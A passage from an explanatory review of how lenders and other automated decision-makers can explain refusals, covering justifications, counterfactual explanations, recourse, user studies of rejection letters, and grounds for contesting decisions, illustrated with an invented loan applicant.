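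Participants did not always want an explanation. Some expected not to understand it, and others thought it might come at a bad time or that the reason would be obvious, as with a fine for running a red light. For strokes, many cared more about accuracy than an explanation, and one said that a good explanation is little comfort if you die. For credit, the lack of an explanation bothered people because they would not know how to improve their score. A British participant said that with job applications, the company would want accuracy but the applicant would want an explanation, and others in the room murmured agreement.

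People in the workshops also wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the ability to ask a decision maker to go beyond the official criteria. The loan applicant might accept that she missed a payment and should normally lose 15 points for it, but ask the bank to overlook it because she was in hospital. She is asking for an exception, not claiming that the lender made a mistake or offering to change her circumstances. No explanation can give her that exception, so she needs to reach someone with the power to make it.

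Negotiable decisions can favour people the decision-maker knows. One American participant spoke fondly of a bank manager in the Old West who would lend to a man because he knew the man's family. People whose families the manager did not know were presumably less likely to get a loan. Banks adopted fixed criteria partly to get rid of such favouritism, and the researchers acknowledge that flexibility can bring unfairness and bias back in.

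Respect and information therefore can't easily replace each other. A list of points can be accurate and still leave the applicant feeling that nobody considered her case. But kind words do not make up for missing reasons, as the experiment with polite but empty messages showed. To show real respect, a letter probably has to include something that takes the lender some effort or limits its freedom, such as a specific reason or the name of a person who will answer.

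### Why an address should count at all

SHAP can show the applicant that her address lowered her score by 8 points compared with the average applicant, but not why a lender should count it. For that she needs a justification, meaning reasons why a decision is appropriate under some norm. Organisational psychologists use the word in a similar sense, but they are interested in whether a justification calms people down.

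Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that lenders, agencies and others who make decisions about people should give justifications along with explanations. They claim that justifications tell people what they want to know, help them decide whether to accept or contest a decision, and encourage everyone who builds or runs a system to think about whether they could answer for it.

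They test none of these claims in their position paper, though the first fits the questions about purpose and legitimacy that Schmude and colleagues heard in interviews. To support the idea that justifications make people more willing to accept a decision, Kolářová and Schmude cite a project in which people affected by a system for distributing donated food helped choose its priorities. These people became more willing to accept even decisions that sent the food to someone else. But helping to choose rules gives people a much stronger reason to accept them than the loan applicant would get from reading about rules the lender had already chosen.

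The third claim is plausible because a bank that has to write down why it uses people's addresses in its decisions may discover that nobody there knows the reason. Kolářová and Schmude point out that people make choices of this kind in every automated system. Some systems apply rules that officials wrote, others reproduce patterns in past human decisions, and others optimize for a target such as repayment, but in each case somebody chose the rules, the examples or the target.

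They propose four principles for writing justifications. Applied to the invented lender's address question, they might work like this:

| Principle | Meaning | What the lender might write |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | It describes values and aims, not just mechanics | We think it fair to consider lawful facts that help predict repayment |
| Argumentative | It includes more than one point of view | Some people move because a landlord sells, which has no bearing on whether they pay their debts |
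| Challengeable | It invites disagreement | If you think we should not count this in your case, here is how to object |
| Relational | It suits the relationship between writer and reader | The text addresses an applicant, not a regulator or an engineer |

A letter like this would soothe applicants less than a good excuse would. By Shaw's reasoning, an excuse works because it ends the argument about what the organisation should have done. A justification that meets these principles keeps that argument open, which is what an applicant with a reasonable objection needs. Applicants could therefore rate the excuse as fairer even though the justification is more useful to them.

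### When a justification becomes public relations

Kolářová and Schmude recognise that an organisation can write justifications that satisfy readers without telling them the truth, and that the system behind those justifications may discriminate. They add that people more readily accept reasons that confirm what they already think. Binns and colleagues similarly worried that a style of explanation could make decisions seem fairer by exploiting people's biases.

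One of the paper's sample justifications shows how easily this could happen. It lists the ethical principles that guided the development of the Austrian employment algorithm, according to the institution behind it. A press office could write such a list without knowing anything about the algorithm. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a second sheet on whether the system meets the principles in practice, and without that sheet the list is of little use to a job-seeker. Their other sample is better because it gives arguments for and against the claim that wrong classifications could harm people.

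A sincere justification can also do little to support the decision itself. Suppose the invented lender writes that it counts years at an address because stability is a sign of reliability. That might justify 2 points a year, which gives the applicant 12 points for her address and a total of 17, below the threshold of 20. It would justify 3 points a year equally well, and she would then have 18 points for her address and a total of 23, enough to get the loan at the same threshold. The stated reason supports counting her address, but her result depended on how many points the lender gave for each year. To justify that number, the lender would need to show how repayment varies with time at an address and explain why it set the threshold at 20.

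For this reason, Kolářová and Schmude want justifications to accompany explanations, whereas *Justifiability and AI* suggests them as an alternative. The explanation gives people facts they can use to test the justification. They argue that if a lender says it ignores race but its decisions look racially biased, the people affected should have a simple way to trigger a review. They do not think applicants should have to police the lender, and they give public institutions the main responsibility for checking whether its decisions are legitimate.

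## Telling people what would change the outcome

A justification might convince the loan applicant that the lender's rules are reasonable, but it would not get her the loan. She may care more about what would have to be different for the lender to approve her than about why it counts her address.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have changed the decision. In its example, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have lent to her if she earned £45,000. This describes how the decision depends on facts about her, not how the model works, so a bank can say it even if the model has millions of parameters or is a trade secret.

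"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" says that counterfactual explanations should help a person understand why she got a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a different result from the same model. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that a similar explanation may be enough for an automated decision.

### Searching for the nearest approval

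Wachter and colleagues reverse the way developers train a model. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the person's data until the model gives the desired score, while changing the data as little as possible. The formula is:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data and y′ is the score she wants. The squared term grows as the score moves further from y′, and d is the distance between the altered data and the real data. The program starts from random values and finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ to give the squared term more weight, repeating until the score is close enough to y′. Different starting values can lead to different counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues count as an advantage because several may be more useful to a person than one.

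The result depends heavily on the choice of distance. They suggest this one:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical person lies from the median. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, whereas adding up squared differences spreads it over many.

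"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" tests several ways of measuring the distance between a person's real data and the suggested changes. The tests use a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a plain squared distance, the program suggested impossible values, including a grade average of −1.6. The recommended distance kept the earlier grades unchanged and gave short, readable answers. One of them told a Black student that the model would predict an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and were white. This answer is strong evidence that the model uses race, but the student cannot act on it.

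### The applicant's three points

The invented lender's applicant has 17 points and needs 20. Any one of these changes would be enough:

| Change | New value | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow €6,000 less | €14,000 | +3 |
| Earn €3,000 more a year | €33,000 | +3 |
| Stay 18 months longer at her address | 7½ years | +3 |

Suppose the median absolute deviation among the lender's applicants is €10,000 for income, €5,000 for the amount requested and four years for time at an address. The distances are then 0.3 for the higher income, 1.2 for the smaller loan and 0.375 for the longer stay. The formula selects the smallest, so the lender would tell her that she needed to earn €33,000. The smaller loan ranks last, although it is the only change she can make today. The formula scales each change by how widely applicants differ, which does not show how hard the change is for any one of them.

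The SHAP list also put the amount requested last, because she asked for only €5,000 more than the average applicant. That gap does not show how many points she could gain, because she could ask for less than the average. An applicant who used the list to decide what to change would leave the amount requested until last, when she should start with it.

Without the missed payment she would have 32 points, but she cannot go back and pay on time. The formula would also fail for this change if more than half of the lender's applicants have never missed a payment, because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which would be zero.

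Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one, and that a single counterfactual may be correct but depend on something the person cannot change. They propose giving people several counterfactuals.

### From a different case to a course of action

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes explaining why someone was refused a loan from recommending how they can get one. In its example, a homeowner called Mario wants a loan for a renovation. A contrastive explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if he earned $10,000 more. A consequential recommendation is that he extend his mortgage from 10 years to 20, so that the bank could approve the loan. Mario can decide to extend his mortgage, but few people can simply decide to earn more.

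Research on recourse tries to produce answers of the second kind. Ustun and colleagues gave the problem an influential form in 2019, which Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, restate as follows:

minimise cost(a; x), such that f(x + a) = approval and a is in A(x)

The letter a stands for a change to the person's data, and A(x) is the set of changes she can make. A program can leave out changes to her age or her past payments, and can let her years at an address increase only one at a time. The cost replaces distance and is supposed to reflect how much effort a change would take her.

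The expression x + a assumes that everything else stays the same. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karimi and colleagues objected to this assumption in 2021. Suppose the applicant can earn €3,000 more only by taking a job in another city. She would gain 3 points for income but lose 12 because moving takes her from six years at her address to none. Following the letter's suggestion would lower her score from 17 to 8.

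Karimi and colleagues treat an action as an intervention in a causal model, which describes how some features affect others. They calculate the score after the action has changed the other features it affects. Sometimes this means a person can be told to change fewer things. If a higher salary will increase her savings anyway, there is no need to tell her to raise both.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, arguing that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that a counterfactual can reveal an error in someone's file without one. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check data, but a poor one of basing major life changes on them. Even with a good causal model of applicants in general, the lender would not know whether this applicant has to move to earn more.

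A lender could ask applicants in advance which features they cannot change and how hard they would find it to change the others, as Budde and colleagues propose. They simulated this with artificial loan data based on a German credit dataset. Four of the seven features in the artificial data can change in principle: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. A program given all the causal relations searched for changes that would reverse each refusal and leave the person with a realistic profile.

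| Features each person could change | Share of people for whom the program found a way to approval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

The researchers set people's limits at random, so the table does not estimate how many real borrowers have no recourse. But it shows how much a claim that "nearly everyone has recourse" can depend on assuming that everyone can change everything. A faster program still found recourse for 99.1% of people who could change only two features, but it did so by relaxing the requirement that suggestions be realistic. Fewer than half of the profiles it suggested were at least as likely as the person's original one.

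### Advice that expires

The advice to wait 18 months also works only if the lender keeps the same rules until then. If it raises its threshold from 20 points to 22 in the meantime, the applicant will come back with her 20 points and be refused again, and she may have turned down a better flat to keep her address.

*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes earlier work by Ferrario and Loi on "unfortunate counterfactual events", in which a lender updates its model and invalidates its earlier advice. Advice can also become invalid without much change to the model, because the world around it changes. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) points out that people can need months to improve something like their debt-to-income ratio, while inflation and interest rates keep moving. In its simulations, even methods designed to withstand such shifts became less reliable over time,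 and they did worse when the trend was stronger.

A sentence such as "we would approve a loan of €14,000" sounds like an offer, even if the lender means only that its model would have approved that amount on the day it refused the applicant. Wachter and colleagues suggest two ways to make the advice dependable. A lender could keep a frozen copy of the model for each person it has advised, or it could agree by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period. A contract would be easy for a smaller loan, which she could accept straight away. Few lenders would want to promise today what they will do in 18 months, so a lender that advises her to wait should probably tell her that it isn't promising approval.

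### Named features that cannot help

Many lenders explain refusals by listing the features that contributed most, and often use SHAP or LIME to find them. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) investigated how often changing one of the listed features would get the person a loan. When no such change would, they say the person has been given "reasons without recourse".

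They propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval, given that a is a feasible change to feature j )

This is the share of possible changes to one feature that would turn the refusal into an approval, counting any knock-on effects on other features. For the invented lender, it depends on which values seem possible:

| Feature | Values considered | Share leading to approval |
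|---|---|---|
| Years at current address | 7 to 30 | 23 of 24 |
| Yearly income | €0 to €100,000, in thousands | 68 of 100 |
| Amount requested | €1,000 to €40,000, in thousands | 14 of 39 |
| Missed payments | 2 to 12 | 0 of 11 |

The address now ranks first, and the amount requested again ranks last among the features that could help. The score counts how many changes would work, not how long they take, and people do not pick changes at random. Cheon and colleagues describe a version that accounts for how hard each change is, which would bring it closer to what the applicant needs. The plain score is most informative when it is zero, because then no change to that feature alone can help her.

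Their most striking result comes from a dataset of 5,842 people and 43 features released by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. They trained a logistic regression, which, like the invented lender's model, adds up weighted features. It refused 56.1% of the people. For each refusal, the researchers listed the four features that LIME or SHAP rated most important. In 92.7% of LIME's lists and 77.3% of SHAP's, the person could not get approved by changing any one feature on the list alone.

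The methods only partly explain these results, because 22.2% of the people refused could not have been approved whatever they changed, and 36.8% would have had to change at least two features together. The other 41.0% could have been approved by changing one feature. SHAP named at least one such feature for 22.7% of those refused, or a little over half of the people who had one. LIME did so for 7.3%, or fewer than one in five of the people who had one. Some people who needed several changes might also have found the right combination in their list, but this test would not count them.

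Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, raised SHAP's figure only from 22.7% to 29.7%. Results also varied with the data. For the same kind of model on a larger dataset of about 120,000 people, 46.8% of SHAP's lists contained nothing useful, while on a small German dataset all of them did.

Even when an applicant knows which feature to change, they may also need to know the direction and amount of the change. On the larger dataset, Cheon and colleagues found a person using 99% of her available credit whom a more complicated model would approve if she reduced this to 66%, but not if she reduced it to 55%. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would get him a loan was a cut of at least $581. An applicant would not guess this from the word "income" in a letter. A lender that finds such a case should fix its model before giving applicants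 advice based on it.

Cheon and colleagues would list only responsive features, meaning those a person could change to get a different decision. If an applicant has none, they suggest that the lender could withhold the explanation and alert developers or regulators. This would spare people false hope, but it could also hide what they most need to see. Responsiveness is a good test for choosing advice but not for deciding which reasons to disclose. The missed payment has a score of zero, so the applicant's letter would omit it. If it belongs to somebody else, she would never learn that it was in her file.

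### Five letters of refusal

The letters that Langer and Valera wrote for their experiment tested whether people prefer advice to reasons. Their 138 participants came from an online research platform and a university. A little over half had applied for a bank loan before. They imagined that they wanted to buy a house and had applied to five banks, and that an AI system at each bank had turned them down. They then read the five rejection letters in random order. The letters were identical except for the explanation:

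- one gave none;
- one blamed an insufficient bank balance;
- one blamed insufficient monthly income;
- one said that they would have a higher chance in future if they increased their monthly income by 10%;
- one said the same about reducing the loan by 10%.

After each letter, participants rated how actionable the explanation was, how attractive the bank was and how fair the decision was. They also rated informational and procedural justice. The table shows differences on scales from 1 to 5.

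| Rating | Any explanation compared with none | Advice compared with a reason | Advice on loan size compared with advice on income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | +1.71 | +0.63 | +0.39 |
| Attractiveness of the bank | +0.87 | +0.38 | −0.20 |
| Fairness | +1.05 | +0.32 | +0.16 (not significant) |
| Informational justice | +1.42 | +0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Procedural justice | +0.71 | +0.10 | 0.00 (not significant) |

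Advice did better than a bare reason on every measure, as the researchers had predicted, but giving any explanation made a much bigger difference than the choice between the two. Advice barely changed how people rated the process, which is understandable, since knowing what to do next does not make a procedure less biased. Even the letters with advice scored only slightly above the middle of the scale for fairness.

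Langer and Valera had expected people to prefer advice about the loan, because asking for less money is easier than earning more. Participants agreed that it was easier, but the last column shows that they found the bank less attractive when it gave this advice. The researchers suggest that people ask for a certain amount because they need it, so a bank that tells them to ask for less is not offering what they came for. The invented applicant can ask for €14,000 today, but if she needs €20,000 to replace a roof, the easier change may be of no use to her.

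Langer and Valera also disclose that they mistakenly used an old version of one letter, which gave the bank balance as the reason when it should have given the size of the loan. As a result, they could not test whether advice helps more when it concerns something easy to change, and only the two letters about income can be used to compare a reason with advice on the same feature.

The advice also contained more information. Unlike "insufficient monthly income," "Increase your income by 10%" shows the reader roughly how far short she fell. Langer and Valera acknowledge that participants may have valued this extra understanding as much as the guidance. Participants also saw all five letters, which makes an empty letter look worse than it might to someone who receives only that one.

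The letters weren't based on a real model, so nobody could test whether the advice worked. The ratings would have been the same if the bank had made up the 10% figure. Langer and Valera warn that people who follow the advice and are turned down again may react especially badly, but their experiment ended before anyone could reapply.

### How far to tell people what to do

A letter can name the income that an applicant would need or go further and tell her how to reach it. Singh and colleagues call the second kind a directive explanation. They showed 54 online workers 15 invented loan decisions and asked them to act as the loan officer who had to explain each one to the customer. Participants ranked three explanations, which for a customer with too much debt might look like this:

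| Type | Content |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | The ratio of debt to income that would change the decision |
| Directive-generic | The same, plus advice to reduce total debt |
| Directive-specific | The same, plus advice to pay off the car loan |

The specific advice was the first choice in 49% of rankings, the generic advice in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 25%.

The loan decision seemed to affect which explanations participants preferred. Six of the 15 customers had received their loan. Three of the four cases in which the plain counterfactual was most popular were approvals, and participants liked that it showed customers how close they were to the limit. The four cases in which it was least popular were all refusals. One participant thought that a customer with an approved loan would not care what might have happened. Singh and colleagues say that 15 cases are too few to settle the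 matter, but the pattern is plausible, because customers who already have a loan don't need to be told how to get it.

The exception was a refusal over low income. Evan earned $30,000 and would have needed more than $42,000, and the directive explanations suggested a promotion, a new job or a second job. Several participants found this condescending or impolite. "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done," one wrote. Singh and colleagues had taken their suggestions from financial advice websites, so people may resent advice in a rejection letter that they would accept if they had looked it up. These participants were also choosing what to send to somebody else, and Evan might have been more offended than they were, or glad of any suggestion.

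### Which changes people accept

In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 online workers to choose between pairs of routes to the same imaginary loan. The researchers had weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change, and participants picked the option that was easier by these weights only 36% of the time. One participant preferred moving from a private employer to a government job over borrowing less. This fits Langer and Valera's surprise about loan size.

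In the main study, 41 people each had two interviews of about an hour. The first interview used 25 choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change income, credit score, type of employment, education and loan amount. In the second, participants chose between an option that was close by the ordinary measure of distance and one that was close when the changes were weighted by those personal estimates. They picked the personalised option 80.2% of the time.

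The interviewers also made a preferred option gradually more demanding until the person gave it up. Most people had a limit for each feature and would not go past it, whatever the option's other advantages. One said that raising their income by more than 20% would mean changing jobs. Another rejected any option that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the figures made no difference, so a lender gains little by rounding €5,257 to €5,500.

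Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings into a model that rules out options beyond a person's limits and then picks the easiest of the rest. It predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.4%), but that is a small sample, and the choices came from the study the model was based on. The finding about personal weights is better supported, because the researchers estimated the weights in one interview and tested them in another.

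A lender would not spend two hours interviewing a refused applicant, but it could ask her in a minute what she cannot change, and some evidence suggests this is the more useful question. Budde and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Koh and colleagues, in which people found it less frustrating to rule out changes or set limits on them, while ranking features by priority took more effort. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Uth and colleagues, in which people were more satisfied when they could express preferences, but following those preferences did not reliably improve their reactions. A lender could exploit this by asking applicants for their preferences and ignoring the answers.

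It may also help to tell people which changes are not worth making. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, study "even if" explanations, such as telling someone who was refused a $70,000 loan that the bank would still refuse her if she asked for $10,000. The invented lender could write that the applicant would still be half a point short even if she borrowed €5,000 less. This might spare her a second failed application.

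An "even if" statement alone doesn't tell people what the real obstacle is, so Aryal and Keane's method adds the feature that keeps the result the same. It gradually changes one feature, such as the loan amount, and looks for another whose influence on the result grows as the influence of the first shrinks. In their user study, people preferred these fuller explanations to plain "even if" statements.

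### Advice that takes the refusal for granted

An applicant who receives advice she cannot follow may be worse off than one who receives none. Budde and colleagues worry that she will blame herself, or be blamed by others, for failing to reverse a decision when the lender never gave her an option she could use. They quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who suspect that the people who most often need recourse also have the least time, money and energy to pursue it. In one of Budde and colleagues' simulations, race had no effect on anyone's finances but did affect which features people could change. That alone made the route to a loan longer for some groups, a difference that would have been missed by assuming everyone had the same options.

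Advice also takes the lender's rules as given. If the applicant thinks no lender should judge her by her address, suggesting that she stay there for another 18 months does not answer her objection. She would have to arrange her life around the rule she objects to, and staying just to gain points would not make her any better at repaying a loan.

The greatest danger is that the decision was wrong. Suppose the missed payment on her file is somebody else's. Her correct score is 32, and at that score she could borrow up to €44,000. A letter advising her to ask for €14,000 would be accurate about the model, respectful in tone and easy to follow. If she followed it, she would get €6,000 less than she needed, and the false entry would still be on her file when she next applied for credit. She might also rate the letter highly, because following its advice got her a loan.

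Wachter and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from changing the next one. They suggest that people change their circumstances when the decision was accurate or when a challenge would be too costly or unlikely to succeed. The applicant cannot tell whether this applies to her until she has seen the facts the lender used. The lender's letter should therefore invite her to check those facts before it suggests that she change her circumstances.

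## Giving people grounds to contest a decision

If the missed payment on the applicant's file is a clerical error, her correct score is 32, which should have got her the loan. She needs to show that the refusal was a mistake rather than learn how to gain another three points.

A person who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and tries to change her circumstances or her request, while a person who contests it thinks it may be wrong and looks for evidence to get it reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial. A bank may be willing to tell an applicant how to qualify next time but prefer that she not discover its mistakes.

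The two aims also require different facts. Recourse depends on things she can change, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns something she cannot, such as her age or race. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual explanation is unlikely to serve both aims.

### Why a false record can go unnoticed

SHAP would give the applicant the same −9 for missed payments whether she missed one or a clerk entered someone else's in her file, because the method describes how the model used the record it received. She knows her own history, so she can catch this error, but only if the letter mentions missed payments.

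Other errors are harder to catch. Suppose the missed payment is real, but she has lived at her address for eight years and the lender's file lists six. The letter gives her −8 for her address when it should give her −4. With that corrected, her score would be 21, enough for the loan. Both −8 and −4 look plausible, and the list doesn't show the six years on file.

Counterfactual explanations can miss errors too. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because a clerical error makes her debts look too high for her income. If the bank tells her the debt-to-income ratio she needed, she can work out that hers is already low enough. But there are many true counterfactuals, and the bank can't know which one would reveal an error it hasn't noticed. Huang and Grote recommend showing people the record and asking them to confirm it. The bank can then correct any errors and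 run the application again.

### Three senses of "correct"

A clerical error is only one way for a decision to be wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define what a correct decision would be and ask what evidence would show that the actual one differs from it. Their definitions, applied to a loan, are:

| Decision | Rule for approval | What it depends on |
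|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | Whether she would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | How likely people with her true features are to repay |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | What the model estimates from the features on file |

Here y is 1 if she would repay and 0 otherwise, x is her true features, and x̃ is the lender's record of them. The true probability of repayment is p, and p̂ is the model's estimate. The threshold τ is the minimum probability of repayment the lender requires to approve a loan. By choosing τ, the lender accepts that it will sometimes refuse people who would have repaid.

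Suppose the lender requires a repayment probability above 90%, and 95% of people with the applicant's true features repay. The epistemically correct decision is to approve her, but because of the false entry, the model estimates 85% and the lender refuses. If she would later have lost her job and defaulted, the refusal was normatively correct, but only by luck. She could still contest it on epistemic grounds, because the facts available at the time did not justify it.

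"Normative" here refers only to the decision maker's own aim, such as lending to people who will repay, whether or not that aim is morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this standard because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and a bank committed to its own principles should correct a decision that breaks them. But the standard does not help an applicant who thinks no lender should count her address. The researchers deliberately leave such ethical objections to others.

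### Errors somewhere nearby

People often hope that someone who sees an explanation that conflicts with common sense will notice the conflict and use it to challenge the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example of such a conflict when they trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, on the German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. The explanation method LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, suggesting that asking for more money helped the application.

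This conflicts with two sensible expectations, that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision and that asking for more money should not help. The model has clearly made a mistake, but the applicant cannot tell whether it was the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382. If it was the approval, the applicant has learned only that someone else would have been wrongly approved.

The example is extreme because the researchers looked for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and let the tree grow without limit. The tree was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a rule that called everyone a good risk. A bank's model should behave better, but the logical problem does not depend on how bad the model is.

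To prove this, they invented a model with a single feature that runs from 0 to 1. If we treat the model as deciding on loans, the feature equals an applicant's true probability of repayment, and the bank lends when the model's estimate is above 50%. For anyone below 0.5, the model wrongly doubles the probability. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, which is correct. An applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 52% and a loan, which is a mistake. The refused applicant can point to a very similar person who got a loan, but has no good claim to one.

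A conflict with LIME shows even less. It can reveal that the model's estimates are off near the applicant, but every decision there could still be right. If the true probability is 60% and the model estimates 80%, the decision is the same for any threshold below 60%.

The argument is less clear-cut for Anchors, which gives conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases. Suppose an anchor shows that the lender refuses nearly all applicants similar to her who have missed a payment, while the applicant believes that a steady job is reason enough to approve someone. If she is right, the lender has wrongly refused somebody, and if she has a steady job, it has wrongly refused her. The researchers' counterexample avoids this problem by using a person to whom the intuitive rule does not apply. But even when she can successfully contest the refusal, it is because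 she knows a correct rule about lending, and the anchor adds almost nothing.

Nearly every model makes some errors, so an error on a similar case is weak evidence that this decision should change, though it may be enough to start a review. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that triggers a review from evidence that overturns a decision. The applicant who could have had the loan by asking for 38 more has a good case for a review.

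Discrimination is an exception. Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be sufficient grounds to contest a rejection, because it concerns the person's own case and a feature that the employer is not allowed to use. But the right counterfactual is hard to get from an employer who would rather not provide it. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would get her the interview. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of forbidden features.

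### Wrong facts

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest is evidence that a feature value is wrong. If the applicant proves that the missed payment isn't hers, and the corrected record produces an approval, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without arguing that its own model is unreliable.

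Both conditions matter. If the file lists her income as €30,000 when she earns €31,000, correcting it raises her score only from 17 to 18. The lender should fix the record, but the correction is not a reason to approve the loan.

She therefore needs to see her record and find out what the model would decide if the record were different. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people test a limited number of alternative inputs. Huang and Grote propose something similar and explain that the limit protects privacy and makes the model harder to reconstruct. For the invented lender, the limit would have to be very low. If the lender returned exact scores, she could work out its formula from her own score and four more queries, each changing one feature. A lender that publishes its points, as SCHUFA does, has already made its formula public.

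Proving the error may be harder than finding it. She can show a payslip to correct her recorded income, but to prove that she did not miss a payment, she may need a statement from the company that reported it.

### Facts the model never considered

A decision can also be wrong because the model left something out. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and a version history of her essay. Every feature the school used may be accurate, but the drafts should change the school's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence.

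The invented lender never asks about savings. Suppose the missed payment is real, but the applicant has €25,000 in the bank and wants to borrow €20,000 for a roof because she would rather spread the cost. Her 17 points are correct for the four features on the form. A lender that also knew about her savings might well consider her likely enough to repay.

The philosophical principle behind this is that people should base beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues add a proof that giving an ideal decision maker more features never increases its wrong decisions on average, but the reasoning holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank lends only to people who seem at least 90% likely to repay. It lends to 200 people who each seem 92% likely to repay, and 16 default. Better evidence would have shown that 100 of them were 99% likely to repay and the other 100 only 85%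 likely. The bank would then have refused the second hundred, of whom 85 would have repaid, so its mistakes would have risen from 16 to 86. The evidence would still have been worth having, because a 90% threshold implies that a default is nine times as bad as turning away a good customer. If each default counts as nine mistakes, the total falls from 144 to 94.

The lender has no model that includes savings, so the applicant has to argue that her savings matter and by how much. She will also mention only facts that help her, which gives the lender a reason to be cautious. Applicants who know what lenders find convincing will do better.

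Huang and Grote describe a case where the knowledge needed to contest a decision is hard to get. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. To argue this, he has to know why the model associates his diet with fatigue and how his illness affects his iron levels.

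### Equally good models that disagree

The most controversial of the three kinds of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that models that are equally accurate overall make different predictions about the same person. These differences can come from the many choices a developer makes while training a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers the training starts from.

Suppose the lender could have used another rule that predicts repayment equally well but deducts 12 points for a missed payment instead of 15. The applicant would have scored exactly 20 and got the loan. If the lender has no reason to prefer its own rule, its decision to refuse her looks arbitrary.

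Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a bound:

probability of an epistemically wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

If 70 of 100 equally good models refuse the applicant and 30 approve her, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. This is because only one decision can be correct, so either the 30 models that approve her or the 70 that refuse her are wrong.

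The smaller of two shares is never more than one half, so this bound cannot show that a refusal is probably wrong. It also describes a model picked at random, not the one that refused her. If 70 of the 100 models approve her and she happened to get one of the other 30, she seems to have a better case, but the bound is still 30%. To make a stronger case, she would have to assume that the majority is more likely to be right. Agreement among the models does not prove much either, because the theorem assumes that the features are accurate, and every model may refuse her if they all use the same false record.

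### Whether a bank would reverse a decision for this reason

A bank can fairly reply that it must use some rule, and that any rule will produce close cases that another reasonable rule would decide differently. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) suggests that we should justify and evaluate policies rather than single actions. If the bank approved everyone whom any good model approved, it would in effect lower its threshold, and lower it further with every model it added. Freiesleben and colleagues do not say how much disagreement between models is enough to reverse a decision.

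The best evidence on how such a policy would work comes from prisons. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia has used since 2009 to assess how likely prisoners are to reoffend. They trained 78 similarly accurate replacement models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave a person the same classification 91% of the time, and all 78 did so in nearly 70% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over people with scores close to the threshold.

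They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, a policy they call "a built-in appeal". Combining this policy with a set of fairer models cut the share of people wrongly labelled as future reoffenders, among those who did not reoffend, from 43.0% under their basic model to 27.8%. But the share of actual reoffenders it missed rose from 17.0% to 31.1%.

Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and they limit their argument to punitive decisions. A loan refusal can do serious harm, but it isn't a punishment, and no similar principle requires a bank to lend when in doubt. The policy also improved overall accuracy, partly because most prisoners do not reoffend. Most borrowers repay, so a bank's decisions might also become more accurate under such a policy, but the bank could still lose money because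 one default can cost more than several good customers bring in.

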